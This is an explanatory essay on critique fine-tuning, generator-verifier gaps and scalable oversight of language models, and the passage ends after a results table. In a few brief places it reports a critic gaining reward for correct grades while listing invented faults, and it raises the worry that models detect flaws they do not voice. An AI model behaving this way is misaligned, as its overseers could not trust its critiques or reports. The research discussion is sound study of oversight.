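# Do training in critique and training in generation reinforce each other in language models?

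## Generators, verifiers and critics, and the four claims made about them

Critique training teaches a large language model to judge answers instead of producing them, as it learns to do in ordinary training. The model receives a question together with a finished answer, and it learns to state whether the answer is right or what is wrong with it.

Since about 2025, a number of researchers have argued that learning to find faults also makes a model better at avoiding them, and that learning to solve problems makes it better at judging solutions. If so, a developer could improve both abilities by alternating between the two kinds of training, and people who need help checking AI output would get a better checker. Most of the training experiments behind this argument use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers, and models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Commercial systems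 are much larger, and people use them for many other tasks.

### One equation, three roles

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used training data from a collection of questions and answers from educational websites, which includes a wrong solution to the equation 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0. Multiplying through by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, and the quadratic formula then yields x = (−25 ± i√4191)/86, where i is the square root of −1. The solution in the collection ends in (−5 ± i√4191)/86 because its last step clears the fraction from the denominator without multiplying the −5 by 5.

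A generator is a model used to produce an answer. It receives the equation and writes a solution, in this case a wrong one. A verifier receives the equation and the solution and returns only a verdict, here "incorrect". It can reach this verdict without solving the equation, by checking the sum of the roots. The two roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 always add up to −b/a, which is −25/43 for this equation, but the proposed roots add up to −5/43. A critic receives the same input as the verifier and writes out what is wrong, here that the −5 should have become −25 when the fraction in the denominator was cleared. It may also give a verdict.

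A critique contains more information than a verdict, so a person can check it against the working and a generator can act on it. It can also be wrong in more ways. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write critiques of the solutions in their collection, and its critique of this one approves each step and ends with the verdict "correct". The correction in their appendix identifies the right fault but keeps an earlier slip (−213 under the square root, where the arithmetic gives −167.64), so it also ends in wrong roots.

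A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded only the format and the grade, and they noticed that the model could earn full reward for a correct low grade while listing faults that the proof did not have. They then trained a second grader to check the listed faults and made its score part of the reward. The second grader's average quality score for the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the grades stayed the same, so checking the grades alone would have missed the improvement. *Critique-RL* (2025) found the opposite mismatch. Rewarding a critic only for the correctness of the generator's output made the critic's feedback more helpful but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong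 ones.

"Generator", "verifier" and "critic" are roles, and the same weights can perform all three, depending on the prompt. A model acts as a generator when it is given the equation and asked to solve it. To get critiques, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and a student's solution, and asked it to explain briefly whether the solution was correct and conclude with "right" or "wrong". In their most demanding runs, Shao and colleagues used a single model both to write proofs and to check them. Because the roles share weights, training in one may improve or worsen performance in the others.

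### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects pairs of inputs and example outputs and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each example output a higher probability. For a question x and an example answer y, training raises log P(y | x), the logarithm of the probability of y given x. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their mistakes. The example output can also be a critique c, with a question and an answer as the input. Training then raises log P(c | x, y), and the model learns to criticise. Wang and colleagues call this critique fine-tuning.

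Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example outputs. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each attempt against a known result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of r − βD, where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for drifting. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt relative to the others. Suppose two of eight attempts at the equation are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing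 from the question.

The alternative to a checking program is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model in training can exploit flaws in a reward model, whereas flattery has no effect on a program that compares answers. But such a program needs a task with a checkable result, which most open-ended requests lack. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the reward in RLVR indicates only whether the whole attempt succeeded, not where it went wrong, which a written critique could show.

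RLVR can train a verifier as easily as a generator. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and one of its own solutions, asked it whether the solution was correct, and had a program check its verdict against the known answer to that question. Developers often combine SFT and RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that starts with SFT and then uses RLVR to refine the result.

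### How a critic can help a generator

There are three quite different channels through which help can flow.

One of the four claims is that critique training transfers to generation. To test this, a developer trains a model only to judge or criticise, then asks the same model for an answer without using a critic. Any improvement must come from how critique training changed the weights. Wang and colleagues measured their main results this way.

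A verifier can also provide the reward signal for training a generator. Its verdicts determine which of the generator's attempts training reinforces, or which ones a developer keeps as examples for further SFT. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes the latter practice as filtering by a critic model. Shao and colleagues used their verifier's grades as the reward for a proof generator. In this kind of training, the verifier can be a separate model, and the generator may never see any criticism.

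In the remaining channel, revision, the generator writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the generator rewrites it, all with the weights unchanged. This requires finding a fault and repairing it, and a model can have one ability without the other. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023) reports one such case. In a related method, selection, the model produces many answers and a verifier picks one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) covers selection at length. Both methods give the user a better answer without improving the generator.

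Success in one channel is little evidence of success in another. After critique fine-tuning raised their model's scores, Wang and colleagues had it criticise and redo its own answers. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the same small amount of randomness in the output for each method. Direct answers were right 78.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when the model criticised its work within the same response, and to 77.9% when it used a separate critique step with up to eight attempts. The drops are small, but the skill that had transferred did not help the model revise its answers.

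*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) allows a similar comparison outside mathematics. A 9-billion-parameter model built web pages, and the researchers scored its first drafts and revisions separately on two benchmarks.

| Training | WebRise, first draft | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 36.9 | – | 23.0 | – |
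| Generation and revision, no critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Generation, then critic and revision | 35.2 | 40.1 | 26.3 | 36.1 |

On WebRise the critic added almost nothing to revision, and first drafts got slightly worse. On WebGen-Bench the critic improved revision substantially, and first drafts improved by about three points, which could be transfer. Without the middle row, a reader would have credited the critic with the whole gain on WebRise. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) warns more generally that a better final response does not establish that the critique caused the gain.

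Researchers nevertheless cite results from one channel in support of another, and even within a channel they mix up questions. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work on self-correction, which they define as refinement while the model is in use. They found individual papers that compared revised answers with first drafts on one task and with rival methods on another. They also concluded that, up to May 2024, nobody had reliably shown a model improving its answers in general tasks through feedback obtained only by prompting. This counts seriously against revision by prompting, but not against transfer. Similarly, a gain from critique fine-tuning does not show that a model can repair its own drafts.

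### The four claims

Critique models were first developed to help human evaluators. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. Both groups worked on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate. From 2025, the emphasis shifted to making models more capable. Wang and colleagues used critiques as training material for generators. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) judged critics by how much they improved the next draft. Chen and colleagues trained a model on verdicts alone to see whether it would solve more problems. The language of oversight stayed in use, and the present case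 for critique training draws on both lines of work. It consists of four claims, each of which could be true even if others are false.

1. Training in critique improves generation. To show this, a researcher must train a model only on verdicts or critiques, measure its first answers with no critic present, and compare them with those of the untrained model and of a copy that received the same amount of training in answering. The origin of the critiques matters as well. When a stronger model writes them, they contain pieces of correct solutions, and the student may be learning mathematics from its teacher rather than learning from the practice of criticism.

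2. Training in generation improves critique. The test is to train a model only on answering and then measure its verdicts and critiques on a fixed set of other models' answers. Letting it judge its own answers invites a simple error. If a generator goes from 50% to 80% correct, a verifier that approves everything also goes from 50% to 80% accuracy without having learned anything. A good test therefore reports separately how many correct answers the verifier accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. Chen and colleagues tested both directions on the same models and report that training in verification improved generation but that training in generation did not bring a corresponding gain in verification.

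3. The two effects feed each other over repeated rounds. Shao and colleagues describe a "synergistic cycle" in which the verifier improves the generator and the generator's new proofs then expose weaknesses in the verifier. Evidence would have to follow both roles through several rounds on fixed tests, next to a run that spends the same computing power on generation alone. One round of mutual benefit is not enough, since the gains could shrink to nothing by the third. A cycle could also run on reward and fresh training data with no transfer at all, so its success would not prove the claims about transfer.

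4. The resulting critic is a better tool for human oversight. This needs experiments with people: those who have the critic's help must find more real faults than those who work without it or with an ordinary critic. It also needs a check on whether the critic overlooks the same mistakes that the generator makes, which is a particular worry when both run on the same weights. Higher benchmark scores cannot settle either point. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for instance, carries "scalable oversight" in its subtitle and reports that critiques from weaker models improve a stronger model's answers on science questions and instruction-following. Those gains are evidence about revision, and a person trying to decide whether to trust the stronger model's answer might benefit from the same critiques or might not.

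## The gap between producing an answer and checking it

A developer who has no answer key can try to improve a model using its own judgments. The model answers each question many times and judges its answers, and the developer trains it on the ones it approved. This works only if the model approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If it approves both at the same rate, the approved answers are no better on average than a random sample of its answers, and training on them teaches the model nothing. The generator-verifier gap measures how much better the approved answers are than such a sample. Where no program can check the results, the claim that generation and critique reinforce each other depends on this gap.

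### Definitions

Suppose a generator is right half the time. It writes two independent answers to a question, and a verifier picks one. Both answers are right in a quarter of cases and both are wrong in another quarter, so the choice matters only in the remaining half, where exactly one is right. If the verifier picks the right answer in 80% of those cases, overall accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%, a gap of 15 percentage points over the generator's 50%. If it picks the right answer in half of them, accuracy stays at 50% and the gap is zero. With two answers to choose from, a perfect verifier would reach 75%.

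The independence of the answers matters here because a generator could also average 50% by always getting the same half of the questions right. Its two answers to any question would then be both right or both wrong, so no verifier could improve accuracy by choosing between them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap for any generator f and verifier g. Write J(f) for the generator's average accuracy. The verifier scores each answer y to a question x, and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution f′:

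f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y)

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

If w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, f′ is the generator with its rejected answers removed. When the same model generates and verifies, the gap measures how much its own verdicts can improve its accuracy. For a single question, the definition reduces to Cov(w, u) / E[w], where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both terms are taken over the generator's answers to that question. The gap is therefore positive exactly when right answers get more weight on average than wrong answers to the same question. It is zero if the verifier can tell only which questions are hard.

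In Song and colleagues' analysis, a model trained on the reweighted answers improves by at least the gap minus ε if its accuracy ends up within ε of the accuracy of those answers. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example above, a gain of 15 points out of a possible 50 is a relative gap of 0.3.

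A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The verifier in the example could have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would accept only the right one in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases. In another 34% it would accept both or reject both, and a coin flip would then pick the right one half the time, which brings the share of correct choices to 80%.

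Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, combine these rates with the generator's accuracy a into a single measure, verifier gain:

gain = precision − a, where precision = a · TPR / (a · TPR + (1 − a)(1 − TNR))

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%, so the gain is 25 points. This is more than the 15-point gain with two answers, because verifier gain is calculated as if the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one.

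A verifier that approves every answer has a verifier gain of zero, but it can still have a high share of correct verdicts. When the generator is right 90% of the time, approving everything gives 90% correct verdicts, compared with 88% for the verifier in the example. Yet the verifier in the example raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 90% to 96%.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question. It predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. But precision is calculated over all the questions together, so a verifier can raise it by rejecting every answer to the hard ones, which does not help anyone who needs those questions answered. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this weakness.

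### Measured gaps in language models

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven model series (three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5), with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have only been pre-trained on text, so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged them in three ways: by simply choosing "correct" or "incorrect", by writing a justification followed by a score or verdict, and by comparing answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

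Most of the experiments used MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The smallest models could solve some of the problems but, like Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, had no gap under nearly all forms of judging. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote a justification before judging. A plain choice without a justification was less reliable, and gave no gap in some models with as many as 32 billion parameters.

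The gaps were also small. When Qwen-2 models wrote a justification before scoring each answer, the gain was 2.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Keeping only answers that passed three different checks raised the larger model's gain to 3.7 points.

In their best-known result, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows steadily with the computing power used for pre-training, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm, but only for some forms of judging. They found no such trend in the absolute gap. Using a larger model's verdicts removes a larger share of its remaining errors, but there are fewer errors to remove. When they varied the verifier and generator separately, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot.

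Outside mathematics, the results depended heavily on the task. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen-2 models on trivia from the Natural Questions dataset and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy (%) | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy (%) | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
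| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia result may simply be because a model that does not know a fact cannot use it to check an answer. The Sudoku result is more surprising. Anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest models benefited from selection, which roughly tripled their accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but little checked Sudoku. If so, a model may be unable to check answers even when checking them is easy in principle.

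They also repeated the cycle of judging and training with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their gap could explain, because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. In a training experiment that measured only final accuracy, this improvement would look like better reasoning.

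Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Two families trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families gained more. This may not contradict the growth that Song and colleagues found, because their models were older and had no such training. Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. A comparison of four families cannot establish the cause. But if they are right, a reasoning model may have a small gap because it has already used its ability to check, not because it lacks one.

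Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on general knowledge, science questions or matrix multiplication. They attribute the low gain on matrix multiplication to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product, but a well-known one exists. To test whether AB = C, one can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A better explanation is that the models didn't use this shortcut, much as the small Qwen models failed to benefit from the simple check for Sudoku.

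### Detecting a flaw and stating it

All these measurements concern verdicts, but in 2022 Saunders and colleagues had already asked whether a model that can tell an answer is flawed can also say what the flaw is. The main task they gave models was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described the setting of a story about King Steve as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

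They trained each model on all the roles together, so that the same weights wrote summaries, judged whether a summary had flaws, and wrote critiques. They then measured three abilities on one scale:

- **Generator (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminator (D):** the quality after the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C):** the quality after the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

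D minus G is a form of the generator-verifier gap. C minus G measures what a person can gain from the model's critiques. D minus C measures how much of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad is missing from its critiques.

Both D and C were higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. Whether D or C was higher depended on the task. Verdicts were more useful than critiques for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A valid critique of a 3-SAT answer only has to name one violated condition. Critiques were more useful than verdicts for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading comprehension. On summaries, the difference between D and C stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability.

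Saunders and colleagues interpret the result on summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they do not express in their critiques. This would be a serious problem for oversight, because people would not be told about flaws that the model had detected. But their discussion also suggests a less worrying explanation. The discriminator might have learned to associate a particular writer's style with flawed summaries, in which case its verdict would often be right even when it had found no specific flaw to report. The measure also somewhat favours critiques, because a person discards the invalid ones, so the model can include criticisms in which it has little confidence.

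Larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found no flaws in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the worst models'. The trend was less clear on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. Larger models could also improve their summaries using critiques, while small ones improved theirs little or not at all. Even for the larger models, rewriting a summary several times without a critique and keeping the best version may have worked at least as well.

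The experiment with people showed the clearest benefit. People who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. They found flaws that a writer had deliberately hidden 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone, and the share of criticisms that the writer considered valid hardly changed (71% against 73%). This is direct evidence that critiques can help human oversight, but people could do this task without help in about ten minutes.

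### Whether checking is easier in general

The usual argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from complexity theory. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. A completed Sudoku grid is a certificate, and so is a list of variable settings that satisfies a 3-SAT formula. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

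Jason Wei extends the idea to practical work in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A team may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. His proposed "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the task's solutions can be verified. Wei does not claim that checking is always easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing it takes only a moment.

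He adds that preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a program is almost as easy to check with a good set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets its signal from such keys and tests. But somebody had to produce them, so success at this kind of checking is weak evidence that a model can judge answers unaided.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether verification is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work to AI, because they will notice when the work is bad. Wentworth doubts that verification is easy even for ordinary household goods, which can be poor in ways that buyers miss. One reply is that checking can be easier than producing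 without being easy. A buyer may overlook the faults of a refrigerator and still find it much harder to build a better one. This is a fair defence of the general claim that checking is easier, but someone who relies on AI output needs to catch the important faults, however hard the output would have been to produce.

In computer science, too, checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Those who argue that checking is easier reply that a customer can refuse any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. This works as long as the customer can tell when something is unclear. It is less reassuring when the program's author has a reason to hide a fault, or when training has favoured work that only looks right.

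Much of the disagreement comes from treating the claim that a fault exists like the claim that none does. It can be easy to check that a particular line of a program has a security hole, but the claim that the program has none covers every line and every possible input. Wei's layperson can see that a website loads but not that it leaks passwords. A person can therefore often confirm a fault that a critic reports, but a critic's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. Saunders and colleagues add that some tasks may not break down into easier checks. Judging a plan for climate change, for example, raises economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

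Alternatively, language models may produce better work than they can judge. *The Generative AI Paradox*, a 2024 paper by Peter West and colleagues, raises this possibility in its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand". Such a model might write a good answer but fail to recognise it among worse ones, in which case its judgments could not guide its training.

### A factorisation, a long proof and an obscure date

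Factorisation is the strongest case for easy checking. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. The difficulty reverses if the task is to produce any large number that is the product of exactly two primes. The generator can multiply two primes together, but a verifier who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it qualifies. In both tasks, checking is easy when the answer includes the factors.

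Long proofs written in ordinary language can be hard to check, even though the purpose of a proof is to let others check a claim, because they skip steps and rely on results that may not apply. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake.

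Pandit and colleagues then had each of the three models check its own solutions. In each solution, the share of steps on which the model's verdicts agreed with the experts' was almost always higher than the share it had got right. The researchers conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

The comparison sets a low bar, however, because a verifier that approves every step already matches the generator's score. If six of the ten steps in a proof are right, both score 60%. To score higher, a verifier needs to catch only one bad step without rejecting a good one. And because every step that builds on a mistake also counts as wrong, finding one early error can earn credit for several steps. The result shows that the models' verdicts on their own proofs were usually better than approving everything, but not that checking a proof is easy or that selecting proofs by these verdicts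 would help much.

The true negative rates give a better idea of the difficulty. The weaker of the study's 29 verifiers approved almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, approved a step that stated a general result after proving it for a single value. To catch the error, it had to notice that the written argument left the other cases unproved.

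When the answer is an obscure date, there is no such argument to inspect. If someone asks when a small railway line opened and the model answers 14 May 1871, then without access to documents it can check the date only against the same memory that produced it. Checking should therefore be no easier than answering, which is consistent with the trivia results of Song and colleagues.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre have since shown in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that the reasoning is too simple. They distinguish factual gaps from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, as when someone recognises great prose but cannot write it. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them with questions that were not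 in the training data.

Every model that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts learned to recognise them before it could produce them. More training usually closed the gap. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old answers when checking.

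Larger commercial models behaved similarly on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When it had to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Guessing helps more with judging, since a coin flip gets half the verdicts right, while a random guess at a score is almost always wrong. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, checking is still higher, at about 0.68 compared with 0.50 for answering.

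Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, one of which was always correct, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that never produces the right date cannot select it from its own answers. Its wrong dates may also be much harder for it to reject than errors supplied by someone else, because its own memory makes them plausible. A model that would not have known when a railway opened could therefore help two people who disagree about the date, but still learn nothing by judging its own guesses. Davidson and colleagues did not test that kind of self-improvement.

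## Critique fine-tuning: learning from written critiques

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) trains a model to reproduce written critiques of finished answers. It is the most direct test of whether training in critique improves generation.

### Why critiques might teach more than answers

The argument for expecting a gain has three premises.

1. A critique contains information that an example answer lacks. It identifies the faulty step and explains the fault, while an example answer only shows one way of getting the problem right.
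2. A model cannot predict such a critique well unless it represents the correct reasoning. To predict the comment that −5 should have become −25 in the quadratic equation discussed earlier, it has to work out in some form what clearing the fraction does to the numerator.
3. The model uses the same representation when it answers questions itself.

Wang and colleagues present the idea mainly by analogy with people, who learn by analysing and correcting answers as well as by copying them. The second premise is the weakest. Most steps in most solutions are fine, so much of a typical critique consists of approving them, which is easy to predict without checking anything. The third premise is an empirical question, since a model could instead learn separate habits for the two kinds of prompt.

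### The original experiment

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, the collection of educational material that contains the quadratic equation. About 65% of WebInstruct is mathematics, and the rest includes business, physics, chemistry and the humanities. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and nobody had verified them. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. Training then maximised

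log P(c | x, y) = Σⱼ log P(cⱼ | x, y, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)

where x is the question, y the answer and cⱼ the j-th token (a word or part of a word) of the critique. The sum covers only the critique. The model reads the flawed answer as context, but training does not push it to write such answers.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies by SFT on 50,000 examples each. The first set contained unchecked WebInstruct answers, the second contained answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the third contained GPT-4o's own answers to the questions used for CFT. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

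| Base model | Untrained | SFT, unchecked answers | SFT, approved answers | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

CFT gave the highest average score on all three models. It beat the best SFT run by 10.4 and 6.7 points on the two Qwen models, but by only 3.5 points on DeepSeek-Math, the one model from another family.

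The gains are also uneven across benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva-Math alone (42.3% against 25.7%) accounts for about two fifths of the lead over SFT on GPT-4o's answers. The 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, has only 30 questions, so the rise from 13.3% to 20.0% amounts to two more correct answers. Wang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint of each model that scored highest on MATH-500, a sample of the test problems from MATH, which is one of the six benchmarks. This probably inflates the MATH scores a little, but it is unlikely to explain the difference because they chose the SFT checkpoints in the same way.

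They then varied the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When GPT-4o criticised the model's own answers instead of those from WebInstruct, the average was 55.1, so the source of the answers made little difference. Critiques about as short as ordinary SFT examples gave 55.2, which rules out length as the main explanation. Mixing in 50,000 worked solutions from AceMath, a high-quality SFT dataset, lowered the average to 54.8, and training on those solutions after CFT lowered it to 51.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflict. That would count against the third premise, which implies that practice in both roles should build the same representation. However, the AceMath solutions alone gave only 49.7, so they may have been less useful for training this model.

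### What the critiques cost

Wang and colleagues report that CFT took 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, while training SimpleRL-Zero from the same base model with reinforcement learning took 1,152. CFT's average score over five benchmarks was similar to SimpleRL-Zero's (50.2 against 48.9), but SimpleRL-Zero did much better on AIME (33.3% against 20.0%).

The 8 hours cover only the training run and exclude the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports both parts for a related method: about 8 GPU-hours for training and about 40 for generating the data, on the older A100 chip. If CFT has a similar total, reinforcement learning still takes about 24 times as many GPU-hours. CFT therefore probably takes much less compute, but the difference is smaller than the training hours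 alone suggest, and it applies only to developers who already have access to a strong teacher model.

### The distillation objection

Training a model on a stronger model's output, called distillation, often works well whatever form the output takes. GPT-4o's critiques can contain pieces of correct solutions, so the gains from CFT may come from distillation and have little to do with criticism.

The SFT run on GPT-4o's answers partly tested this, because it used the same teacher and questions. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT gained 19.3 points over the model before fine-tuning, while imitating GPT-4o's answers gained 12.6. That leaves 6.7 points, about a third of CFT's gain, that could be specific to critiques.

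Even that third is open to doubt, because GPT-4o wrote its answers from the question alone but wrote its critiques with someone else's worked attempt in the prompt, which may have helped it produce better mathematics. A fairer control would have GPT-4o read the flawed attempt and write a corrected solution for the student to imitate. The run with a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, has no matching control, because Wang and colleagues did not train a model on GPT-4o-mini's own answers. They compare the run's average of 52.0 with the 40.4 from SFT on approved answers, but 52.0 is only 1.6 points above SFT on GPT-4o's answers.

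The student trained on critiques scored 67.5% on AMC 2023, another school competition, where GPT-4o scored 47.5%. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because the student can hardly have copied an ability that its teacher lacked. But the student trained on GPT-4o's answers also beat GPT-4o, scoring 62.5%. Both forms of training seem to have brought out ability that the model already had from pre-training.

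Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and found errors in about 20%, such as a missed mistake or an objection to a correct step. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The model improved this much despite such errors, which also suggests that it may be learning something more general than the content of each correction.

### An unreliable critic of its own work

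The trained model was still not a dependable critic. As reported earlier, its accuracy fell when it criticised and redid its own answers. Wang and colleagues show two of its attempts at an easy question, which asks how many ways one bowl can be paired with one glass, given four bowls and four glasses in the same four colours. In one attempt, the model assumed that the colours must match, answered 1, and then approved this answer, even though the question gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. In the other, it correctly answered 16 and then rejected its answer.

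They tested only the full cycle of criticising and redoing answers, and did not report what share of right and wrong answers the model accepted. The experiment therefore shows that critique training improved generation, but it leaves the effect on critique largely unmeasured.

### One problem and 600 critiques

A follow-up, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie et al., 2025), reduced the training questions to one, about the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, critiqued all 100. After filtering, 600 critiques remained. As a control, the researchers had the same seven commercial models solve the problem and trained on 600 of their correct solutions.

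| Model | Untrained | SFT, one problem | SFT, 40,900 problems | Reinforcement learning, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
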